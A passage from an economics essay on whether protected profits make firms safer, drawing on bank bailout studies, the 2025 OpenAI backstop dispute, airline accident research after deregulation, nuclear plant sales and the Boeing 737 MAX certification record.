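A guarantee may also make a bank's competitors less careful. A protected bank borrows cheaply, so it can offer savers more and charge borrowers less. Its unprotected rivals must then accept thinner margins, which reduces their franchise value. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, tested this using 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in thirty OECD countries.

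They used ratings from the agency Fitch, which judges how likely a bank is to receive outside support. A bank with the best support rating counted as certain to be rescued, one with a middle rating as having an even chance, and one with the worst rating as having none. They treated publicly owned banks as certain to be rescued and most unrated private banks as having no chance. For each bank they then calculated

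protected rivals = sum of (rival's chance of rescue × rival's share of the country's bank assets).

When every bank in a country is included, the measure was 77 percent in Germany, 65 percent in the United Kingdom and 28 percent in the United States.

When this measure was ten percentage points higher, a bank's problem loans, which averaged 2.8% of assets, were 0.56 percentage points higher. Its capital was 1.1 points lower, compared with an average of 9.3. Interest margins were 0.19 to 0.34 points thinner, as the franchise-value explanation requires. A bank's own chance of rescue did not appear to increase its risk, except among publicly owned banks. For private banks, the value of cheap funding may have offset the temptation to gamble.

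Most of the comparison is between countries, which differ in many other ways. Among banks in the same country, the link with problem loans remained, but the link with capital was no longer statistically significant. These results relied on countries such as Finland and the Netherlands, where a few large banks dominate. In the German experiment, the theory also predicts that the savings banks' rivals should have become safer when the guarantees ended, but their returns became more volatile. The recession of 2002 and 2003 may be the reason, or the rivals may have taken on the risky customers whom the savings banks turned away.

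### Expected rescues and bad loans

Governments rescue banks that are in trouble, so rescues and risk would go together even if no bank had gambled in the hope of a rescue. To address this problem, Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used regional politics, which they assumed affects a bank's chance of rescue but does not directly affect its risk. Their data cover all the rescues and distressed exits of German banks from 1995 to 2006. An increase of two standard deviations in the expected chance of a rescue raised the probability of official distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

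The method works only if regional politics affects risk in no other way. A politician who is willing to rescue a local bank might also press it to lend to favoured businesses. The working paper, Dam and Koetter (2011), also compared ways of restraining the banks. Direct action against managers reduced the moral hazard, penalties reduced it less, and warnings did not reduce it.

Afonso and colleagues used a newer Fitch rating that measures only support from governments, not from parent companies. They studied 224 banks in 45 countries from 2007 to 2013, although 85 percent of the observations came from American banks. Each additional notch of expected support was associated with an increase of nearly 0.2 percentage points in the ratio of impaired loans (those in or close to default) to assets, or about 8 percent for the average bank. The link was stronger at banks with weaker credit ratings.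 Results for American banks alone were similar.

Reverse causation is harder to exclude here. If a government steps in when it sees losses coming, support will rise before loans go bad even if the bank does nothing differently. Fitch raised its rating of government support for Bank of America's main bank by two notches in January 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis. Afonso and colleagues adjusted for each bank's credit rating and pointed out that the link between support and impaired loans did not fade over the following quarters, but they acknowledged that they could not completely rule out reverse causation. When they compared each bank with itself at other times, the link appeared only after seven quarters.

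The four studies agree less about protected banks than their titles suggest. Publicly owned banks took more risk under guarantees in both the savings-bank study and the comparison of OECD countries. The evidence on private banks is mixed, as would be expected if cheap funding and protection from failure had opposite effects on risk. None of the studies separates rescues that wiped out shareholders from those that did not, though the theory implies that this distinction matters a great deal.

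### A backstop for OpenAI

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warned that AI companies might cut corners if they expected the state to protect them, but described the evidence as mixed. The question became a public dispute in early November that year, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, discussed data-centre financing at a *Wall Street Journal* conference. According to Tangermann's *No Bailouts*, she suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its data-centre commitments.

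OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, as Tom's Hardware reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one developer failed, others would take its place. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted officials who said the idea was not under consideration.

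On November 18, after these denials, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, asked the White House whether it planned to use public money to support AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In her letter, she raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy to make a rescue unavoidable. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, pointed to OpenAI's infrastructure deals with other countries and its partnerships throughout American business. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, had argued on November 7 that technology companies are unlike banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

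Official denials weaken an implicit guarantee only if investors believe them. Sacks's reason would be convincing in a crowded industry. If there were only two or three leading developers, the others might be unable to take over a failed company's customers quickly, and the government would find it harder to refuse a rescue. A policy that limited the number of developers to protect their rents could therefore also make them more confident of being rescued. Refusing is harder still if several companies are in trouble at once. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski note that banks may choose to take the same risks as one another if they think this makes a rescue more likely. AI developers that all borrow to build data centres would be exposed to the same fall in demand, whether or not they intended to share that risk.

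The hope of a prize makes this protection more dangerous. With a prize of 10, a rescue that let the owners keep half their franchise would raise the threshold in the base example from 19 to 38. Cheap government-backed loans could also pay for a faster race, but they would reduce the pressure on a company that gambles because it is about to run out of money.

### Bankruptcy, liability and regulation

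A loan guarantee would protect a developer's lenders if its data centres lost money, but it would not by itself protect the developer from lawsuits or safety rules. The difference matters because a company can harm outsiders without going bankrupt, and its bankruptcy may harm only its investors and staff.

The effect of a public guarantee depends heavily on the kind of protection it provides, as the ferry company example shows. The company has $5 million of assets and a $40 million franchise. Its yearly inspection costs $300,000 and reduces the chance of a sinking by one percentage point.

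| Government's promise | Owners' loss if the ferry sinks | Value of the inspection to the owners | Do they pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45 million | $450,000 | Yes |
| It repays the lenders but wipes out the owners | $45 million | $450,000 | Yes |
| It rescues the company and leaves the owners half the franchise | $25 million | $250,000 | No |
| It limits damages to $1 million and protects the company's licence | $1 million | $10,000 | No |

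The inspection prevents $2 million of expected damage in every row. The promise in the last row discourages the inspection most, although the promise involves no bailout and might cost taxpayers nothing. The studies of banks concern protection from insolvency, as in the second and third rows, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a government limits a firm's liability or relaxes its rules. A government might do either for a company whose products it needs, as the United States needs Boeing's military aircraft.

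In an interview published on the day of Friar's remark, Altman said he thought "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", Gizmodo reported. Taken alone, the phrase could refer to a developer's debts or to the damage its systems might do. If the government compensated the victims of an AI disaster but let the developer's owners lose everything, the owners would have as much reason to be careful as before. If it paid the damages for the developer and let the company continue, the owners could keep most of their franchise even after the kind of failure that matters most to everyone else.

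## Airline profits and accident records

Most bank studies measure the danger to the bank itself. Airline accident records are better evidence of whether profitable firms take more care not to harm others, because a careless airline can kill its customers and people on the ground. Competition among American airlines also increased suddenly after Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978. Until then, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled both. Critics predicted that airlines with thinner profit margins would skimp on safety.

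### Accident rates after deregulation

Flying became safer after deregulation. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991), an article in favour of deregulation, reports that major airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 from 1978 to 1990. Passenger deaths fell from 168 to 122 a year, although people were flying much more.

Accidents had already been falling for decades, thanks to jets, radar and better pilot training, so these averages do not show what deregulation did. The economist Nancy Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, tested for a break in the trend:

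ln(accidents per departure) = a + b × year + c × D

where D is 0 before 1978 and 1 from then on. If deregulation had made flying more dangerous, c should be positive. From 1955 to 1986 the accident rate fell by about 6.4 percent a year, and c was negative but not statistically significant. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, the review that the first *International AI Safety Report* later cited, extended the data to 1990. There was still no significant break, though the rate had been slightly above the trend since 1987.

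Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found more reason for concern. He projected the 1960 to 1978 trend in the accident rate forward to 1996 and found that the actual rate had levelled off around 1980, well above the projection. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling, partly because trips grew longer and most of the danger comes at take-off and landing. Savage doubts that deregulation caused the levelling off, because the large gains of the 1960s and 1970s had come from new technology, and in 1996 the airlines still relied on the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s as in 1980.

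The causes of accidents also give little sign that airlines skimped on maintenance. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell faster than others, whereas neglected maintenance should have made them fall more slowly. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, established airlines' total accident rate fell by 54 percent and their rate of accidents from equipment failure fell by 71 percent, according to figures from Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn that Rose reports.

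Kennet (1993), *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, studied maintenance directly, using engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines for longer between major overhauls, but the engines did not shut down in flight any more often. Kennet suggests that competition led airlines to schedule overhauls more efficiently, and perhaps to do better work on each one. Kennet (1994), *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance*, supports this reading. Its model of an airline weighing the cost of an overhaul against the risk of engine failure fits airlines' behaviour only after deregulation. Before then, they may have overhauled some engines too early, which added cost without improving safety. Both studies use the same small sample of 42 engines, and engine shutdowns are only one kind of safety problem in flight.

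Airlines that entered the market after 1978 have a more worrying safety record than established ones. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated that from 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on new ones. But only three of the nineteen new airlines had a fatal accident, each had only one, and several studies found no difference in total accidents. For 1991 to 1995, Savage found that new airlines had 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 5.1 at established ones. A new airline has little franchise value to lose, which under the hypothesis would make it less safe, but it also has little experience, and the effects of the two cannot be separated using these records.

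Even if the accident rate had clearly worsened, it would be hard to attribute the change to lost rents. The old rules stopped airlines from competing on fares, so they competed on service, much as banks under Regulation Q competed by giving away toasters. This competition had already used up some of the profit that the rules protected. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also kept its safety rules throughout. Any policy that raises fares to protect airline profits also puts some people at greater risk, because they will drive instead. Savage estimated that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air and prevented 200 to 300 on the roads.

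### Margins and accidents at 35 airlines

The aggregate record might hide a link between profit and safety at individual airlines. To look for one, Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The measure of profit was the operating margin:

operating margin = 1 − (operating expenses / operating revenue)

An airline that takes in $100 million and spends $95 million running its flights has a margin of 5 percent before interest and tax. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens.

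The average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year, and many had none, so an ordinary regression would suit the data badly. Rose used a Poisson model, which is designed for counts of rare events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and whether it was based in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. Each year also had its own term to account for new technology and other changes that affected every airline.

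The estimate of b was −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. At the average rate for 1981 to 1986, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The standard error was 0.537, so the data are compatible with anything from a 14 percent reduction to no effect. The estimated effect on fatal accidents was larger but less precise.

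Managers who are good at making money may also be good at preventing accidents, so profit could go with safety without causing it. Rose therefore ran versions of the analysis with *carrier fixed effects*, which compare each airline only with its own long-run average. If the link came only from lasting differences in management, it should disappear in these versions, but the estimated link became stronger and more precise. After a more profitable year than usual, an airline tended to have fewer accidents than usual the next year.

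This is good evidence that money affects safety, but it does not show that the fear of losing future rents is the reason. Suppose an airline could spend $1 million on repairs that would save it $1.5 million in expected losses. A solvent airline would pay for them, but one that had run out of cash and could not borrow would put them off, even if it had a valuable franchise to protect. Rose names three possible causes of the link, which she could not separate with the available data: lack of cash, limited liability near bankruptcy, and weaker incentives to protect a reputation. Only the last two resemble the franchise-value argument.

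Savage also suggests that the link between profit and safety may reflect the period studied. Three-quarters of the data come from before deregulation, when airlines were replacing older aircraft with safer jets, and richer airlines could do so sooner. Profit would then have improved safety by paying for new aircraft, and the effect might be weaker once every airline had the jets.

### Small airlines and large ones

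The average combines different results for small and large airlines. Rose estimated separate effects for three size groups, and did the same for *incidents*, which are hazardous events that cause no deaths, serious injuries or major aircraft damage. The incident data cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table uses the fixed-effects estimates to show the change associated with a margin five percentage points higher.

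| Departures per year | Airlines in accident data | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | −13% | −19% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −9% | −13% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | −3% (not significant) | +4% |

Profit had a clear effect at the smallest airlines but no clear effect on accidents at the six largest (American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir). Without fixed effects, the estimate for the large airlines was almost exactly zero. The accident data are too sparse to rule out chance as the explanation for the differences between size groups, but the incident data do rule it out.

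Incidents are more common than accidents, but counts of them are less reliable because airlines have some freedom to decide what to report. A careful airline may report more of its near misses. This could explain why large airlines reported more incidents when their margins were higher, if they spent some of the profit on better monitoring. At small airlines the bias probably works the other way. If those in financial trouble hid some of their incidents, the true link between low profit and danger would be stronger than the table shows.

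Rose offers several reasons why low profits might affect safety less at large airlines. They can borrow more easily or draw on reserves, and the FAA may watch them more closely. They also fly more often, which makes their accident record a better measure of how safe they are, so passengers and insurers are more likely to notice if they economise on safety. The study left out commuter airlines for lack of data, so even its "small" airlines were large by the standards of the whole industry.

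### Debt, bankruptcy and profit targets

Other researchers have had mixed results. Before Rose, Devra Golbe studied 11 large American airlines in the 1960s and found slightly more accidents at profitable ones, but the difference was not significant and the sample was small. William Evans then studied about 100 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and got estimates close to Rose's. Sunder Raghavan and Dawna Rhoades covered 1980 to 2002, almost entirely after deregulation. Savage reports in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that they too found fewer accidents at profitable airlines overall, with no significant link among the 12 major airlines and a weak one among the 18 regional ones. The effect of profit on smaller airlines therefore did not depend only on buying the first jets.

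Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal measured financial health by bond ratings, which reflect how likely a company is to repay its debts. They reached a similar conclusion, according to Stamolampros's *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (2022). A bond rating measures solvency more than current profit, and an airline can have a good rating because it owes little rather than because it earns a lot.

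*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) studied 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987. According to Savage, profit made no significant difference at large airlines, while small airlines with higher margins had more accidents. Small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, so some may have raised their margins by spending less on it. Among small airlines with positive equity (more assets than debts), those with more debt were safer, but airlines with large debts and negative equity were more dangerous.

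The results for airlines with negative equity fit the base example. Once the owners' own money is gone, only the franchise gives them a reason to choose the safe project. But an insolvent airline does not always gain by taking risks. Rose pointed out that other airlines usually bought a failing carrier rather than letting it close, and that a series of accidents would lower the price they would pay. Owners who hoped to sell therefore still had a reason to avoid accidents.

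Pilots noticed the effects of financial trouble. In a 1986 survey by their union, which had its own reasons to criticise deregulation, about half said their airline had postponed maintenance on too many aircraft parts. Leon Moses and Savage found that pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say that training was inadequate and maintenance had got worse. Yet no passengers died in 1980 or 1986, even though several well-known airlines were in serious financial difficulty in those years. Savage suggests that the airlines may have been lucky. They may also have benefited from earlier spending, since well-trained pilots and well-maintained aircraft stay safe for a while after an airline runs short of money. If so, a study that measures safety only one year after financial trouble will miss some of the damage.

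The total effect on deaths was probably small. Savage noted that airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection made about 960,000 flights a year in the mid-1990s. If their accident rate was 14.8 percent higher, as Rose's estimates imply for an airline with margins two standard deviations below average, their financial difficulties caused about 2.5 additional deaths a year.

Fuel prices provide another test, because an airline's safety record does not affect the price of oil. Stamolampros studied monthly US accidents and incidents from 1990 to 2014, and found that they rose 8 to 9 percent three months after a 10 percent rise in fuel prices. That is a surprisingly large increase. Fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of an airline's costs, so if fares stayed the same, the higher fuel price would reduce its margin by about 2.5 percentage points. Rose's main estimate implies that this would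 increase accidents by only about 2.4 percent. The effect also appeared only at a delay of three months, so it may be partly chance.

Peter Madsen proposed in 2013 that profit affects an airline's safety only in relation to what the airline hopes to earn. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, using 915 accidents that ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. According to a summary by Brigham Young University, where he worked, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. For every 10 percent that its results differed from the target, in either direction, accidents became 7 percent less likely. Managers who can almost reach a target may take small risks to get there, perhaps without realising it, while those far above or below it have less reason to take them. This could explain why studies that looked for a straight-line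 relationship between profit and accidents disagreed.

Madsen's result contradicts the idea that more profit always means more safety, but we can learn little from it about how lasting rents affect safety. The profit targets reflect an airline's recent performance. An airline with a secure monopoly that earned 20 percent every year would always be at its target, and so would one that earned 3 percent every year on crowded routes. The theory would predict the same danger at both, although the monopoly has a much more valuable franchise.

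### What a crash costs an airline

Profits from market power can make an airline careful only if a crash would destroy much of them. Insurance covers most of the direct cost of a crash, including the aircraft and victims' claims. The airline's own losses come mainly from higher insurance premiums and from passengers who no longer trust it.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, measured how investors and travellers reacted to fatal accidents. In the 62 cases with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5 percent over two days, a loss Rose puts at $12 million in 1990 prices. Before deregulation, demand for the airline's flights hardly changed after an accident. After 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, airlines seemed to lose the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months,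 though this effect was barely statistically significant. The traffic and share-price estimates are hard to reconcile, because the lost traffic implies more than $100 million in lost revenue, far more than the fall in share value.

Investors may react more strongly when the airline is to blame. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that shares fell by 2.3 percent over two days after 34 crashes caused by pilot error. Shares fell about half as much after crashes that were not the airline's fault, but there were too few cases to be sure of the difference. Higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of the loss after pilot-error crashes. Savage describes research which found that Taiwanese travellers reacted more strongly to accidents than Americans did. A Taiwanese airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after an accident.

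These penalties are small compared with the harm. Suppose an airline is worth $1 billion, and a training programme costing $500,000 a year would reduce its yearly chance of a fatal crash by one percentage point. If a crash takes 2 percent off the airline's value, the programme saves its owners an average of $200,000 a year, so they have no financial reason to pay for it. If a crash would destroy the whole airline, the programme saves them an average of $10 million a year. The more general condition from the theory of rents depends on the share of V that an accident destroys, which seems to be about a fiftieth for an ordinary crash.

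Savage expresses the same incentive through an airline's total safety cost per flight:

expected cost = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

Here S is the chance that the flight does not crash, e(S) is the cost of prevention, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. The airline's total expected cost is lowest where the marginal cost of safety equals D. A larger franchise therefore leads the airline to choose more safety only if it raises D. Airlines might provide more safety than this to attract passengers, but passengers can seldom tell which of two ordinary airlines is safer, so they are unlikely to pay more for the safer one.

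The average share price reaction to a crash may still understate how harshly passengers would punish a dangerous airline. Even a careful airline can crash, so travellers and investors may learn little from an accident. Rose points out that shares would move little after a crash if passengers could not recognise a dangerous airline, but also if they punished one so quickly that no airline dared to become dangerous.

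Regulators can also destroy an airline's franchise value when passengers would have left it intact. In 1996 a fire on board brought down a DC-9 near Miami operated by ValuJet, a fast-growing new airline. Savage recounts that the investigation exposed maintenance problems and the airline had to suspend operations. An airline that expects to be grounded for neglecting maintenance has much more than 2 percent of its value at stake. The deterrent depends on inspectors finding the neglect, and Savage notes that the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5 between 1978 and 1985.

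### Financial distress and market power

An airline can have either a shortage of money or intense competition without the other. The table shows four invented airlines with the same aircraft and routes of the same length.

| | Little debt | Heavy debt |
|---|---|---|
| Only airline on most of its routes | Has rents to protect and cash for repairs | Has rents, but most of its income goes to lenders |
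| Rivals on every route | Has few rents, but can pay for repairs | Has few rents and little cash |

Studies of debt, bond ratings and bankruptcy compare the table's two columns, while the franchise-value hypothesis is mainly about its two rows. If indebted airlines are dangerous because they cannot pay for repairs, a regulator could require them to hold more capital or inspect them more often, without protecting them from competition. Rose suggests using the results to decide where to send inspectors.

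Rose's operating margin looks more like a measure of market power. It leaves out interest payments, and it resembles the Lerner index with average cost in place of marginal cost. But the fixed-effects estimates, which provide the strongest evidence that profit affects safety, reveal little about market power because they compare each airline with its own average. If one airline dominates its main airport and has a margin of 15 percent in a normal year, while another has rivals everywhere and a margin of 5 percent, the lasting 10-point gap drops out. The estimates rely instead on how recessions, fare wars and fuel prices change each airline's margin from year to year. These changes affect an airline's cash, but a single bad year may hardly affect the value of a franchise that will last for decades.

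A direct test would measure how many rivals each airline faces on its routes and average this across its whole network, as Jiang and colleagues did for banks with subsidiaries in several states. Comparing accidents on competitive and uncompetitive routes would not be enough because, as Savage explains, an airline moves aircraft and crews around its network and so chooses one level of safety for all of it. Researchers would also need changes in competition that have an outside cause, such as a merger between two rivals or the opening of a restricted airport, since a badly run airline may attract new rivals.

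According to Stamolampros, Yongmin Chen and Philip Gayle found that airline mergers reduced service quality on routes where the two airlines had competed directly. The mergers had increased market power on those routes. But passengers notice bad service much sooner than poor maintenance, so competition may improve service without improving maintenance.

Stamolampros also tested concentration across the whole American industry and found some support for the hypothesis. In months when the Herfindahl index rose by 1 percent, there were about 3 percent fewer accidents and incidents than otherwise expected. The estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level in his main model, but at the 5 percent level in most of his alternative models. This is weak evidence about market power because a national index doesn't show which airlines compete on each route. Concentration would also rise and accidents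 would fall if small, less safe airlines cut their flights or closed, even if no airline became more careful.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

American nuclear power shows that a firm without protection from competition can still have a lot to lose. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, mostly around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices meant to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those that utilities kept. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and on some measures it improved, even as they produced more electricity.

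The likely reason is that a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce power for $20 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $40. The owner cannot control the price, so it has no market power, but it earns $480,000 each day the reactor runs. A fault that shuts the reactor for a month costs it $14.4 million. A regulated utility could often pass much of that loss on to its customers, so it had less reason to prevent the fault. Opening the market may therefore have increased the owner's losses from carelessness, even though it removed a protected price.

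The sales also changed who ran the reactors. Some buyers already operated several others and could bring experience that a small utility lacked, so competition may not explain all of the improvement. Owners also have the strongest incentive to prevent faults that stop production, which are common enough to measure. Meltdowns are too rare for Hausman's data to show whether they became less likely, and one could do far more damage than the owner would have to pay for.

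## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets and are better sheltered from new competitors than any airline. When the FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, airlines had ordered more than 3,600. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX it delivered. If valuable future profits make a firm careful, Boeing should have been careful with this aircraft. But two nearly new MAXs crashed, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

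The fullest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and contracts quoted in the report are harder to dispute than its judgements about motive.

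### New engines for an old aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, and promised it would cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. Boeing did not seem worried. The next month James Albaugh, the head of its commercial aircraft division, told employees he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He expected it to design a new small aircraft instead, perhaps for the end of the decade.

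That spring the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say that American, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing launched the MAX in August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion. A new design would also have taken longer, and Boeing feared losing more customers to Airbus in the meantime.

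The 737, which first flew in the 1960s, sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. If the nose rises too far, the wings can stall, meaning they lose lift. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically.

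### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Airlines save money if pilots who already fly one model can switch to another without simulator training. Boeing made avoiding this training a design objective for the MAX. In December 2011 it agreed in a contract with Southwest Airlines to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

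This objective influenced decisions about safety equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computer-based speed indicator that pilots could check against the measured airspeed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In June of that year, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

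The FAA provisionally approved computer-based training in 2016, estimating that it would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 opposed it and talked one airline out of it. He told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

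Boeing had several warnings about MCAS. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety problem, and a colleague replied that they probably were not.

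By then Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave it more control over the tail at low speeds. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. One of the managers, Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly.

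A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS in both crashes. A mechanic had just installed a refurbished sensor on the Indonesian aircraft, operated by Lion Air. On the next flight its false readings activated MCAS, but an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would disable the system. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The following day MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. The airline's failures therefore contributed to the first crash, but the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight.

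### What Boeing told the regulator

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, do certification work on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

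Hours after the managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing also learned in August 2017 that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on more than 80 percent of MAXs. The alert was not essential for certification, but it was part of the approved design. Boeing planned to fix it in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines about the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

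In December 2018, two months after that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate covered decades of flights by a growing fleet, so officials may have thought the risk over a few months was small. In January 2019, Boeing was still arguing that pilots needed only printed material about MCAS.

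### Pressure to meet the schedule

Managers of the MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to major milestones. In 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. The factory was also under pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to the general manager that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met, Pierson said the military would stop production in such conditions. By his account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production.

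Both crashes involved a design flaw in MCAS, so conditions in the factory are better evidence of Boeing's priorities than of what caused the crashes.

### What Boeing had to lose

The order book gives a rough estimate of the MAX's franchise value. At $12 million to $15 million each, 3,600 aircraft would bring in $43 billion to $54 billion. Boeing would earn this over many years, and part of it would be a normal return on investment rather than rent, but the estimate leaves out all future orders.

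Boeing was not short of money either. The economist William Lazonick calculated that from 2013 to 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends. The total was six times the estimated cost of a new design. Boeing's shortcuts therefore differ from those of an airline that cannot pay for repairs. But a new design may have looked less affordable when Boeing made the decision in 2011, because it was spending heavily on another new aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. One analyst estimated its production losses on the 787 at more than $26 billion by January 2015.

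By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, and it had lost money in 2019. Airlines cancelled hundreds of MAX orders in 2020, though the pandemic would have led them to cancel some anyway.

Avoiding simulator training turned out very badly for Boeing, but it may not have looked like a bad financial decision in advance. The table compares what Boeing might have lost by accepting the training with the $19 billion that the crashes cost it. The last column shows how much avoiding the training would have had to raise the chance of such a disaster for shareholders to expect a net loss. The third row is hypothetical.

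| What simulator training might have cost Boeing | Amount | Break-even increase in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on Southwest's firm orders | $0.2 billion | 1% |
| Discount on Southwest's firm orders and options | $0.39 billion | 2% |
| A tenth of all MAX orders going to Airbus, at $12 million each | $4.3 billion | 23% |

An extra risk of 2 percent was enough to make the gamble a mistake if Boeing was only avoiding the Southwest discount, but a much larger risk could have seemed worthwhile if it expected to lose many customers to Airbus. A rival can thus make a firm less careful even when the firm has tens of billions of dollars to lose.

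Boeing also kept most of its customers in the end. In June 2026 it had 4,870 unfilled orders (Corry, 2026, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*), more than airlines had placed before the MAX entered service. Airlines that wanted a similar aircraft could buy only from Airbus, which had a long waiting list too. Market power gave Boeing more to lose, but also made the company's business harder to destroy. The US government had its own reasons to keep Boeing, a major military supplier, from failing.

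### Complacency, rivalry or managers' incentives

Most of the record describes people in a hurry, which is evidence against the explanation that Boeing's secure position made it complacent. Complacent managers do not usually install a countdown clock or cut testing hours. Albaugh's dismissal of the A320neo does fit complacency, as does the plan to leave a broken alert for three years. Updating a design from the 1960s could also be the choice of managers who wanted to avoid a harder project.

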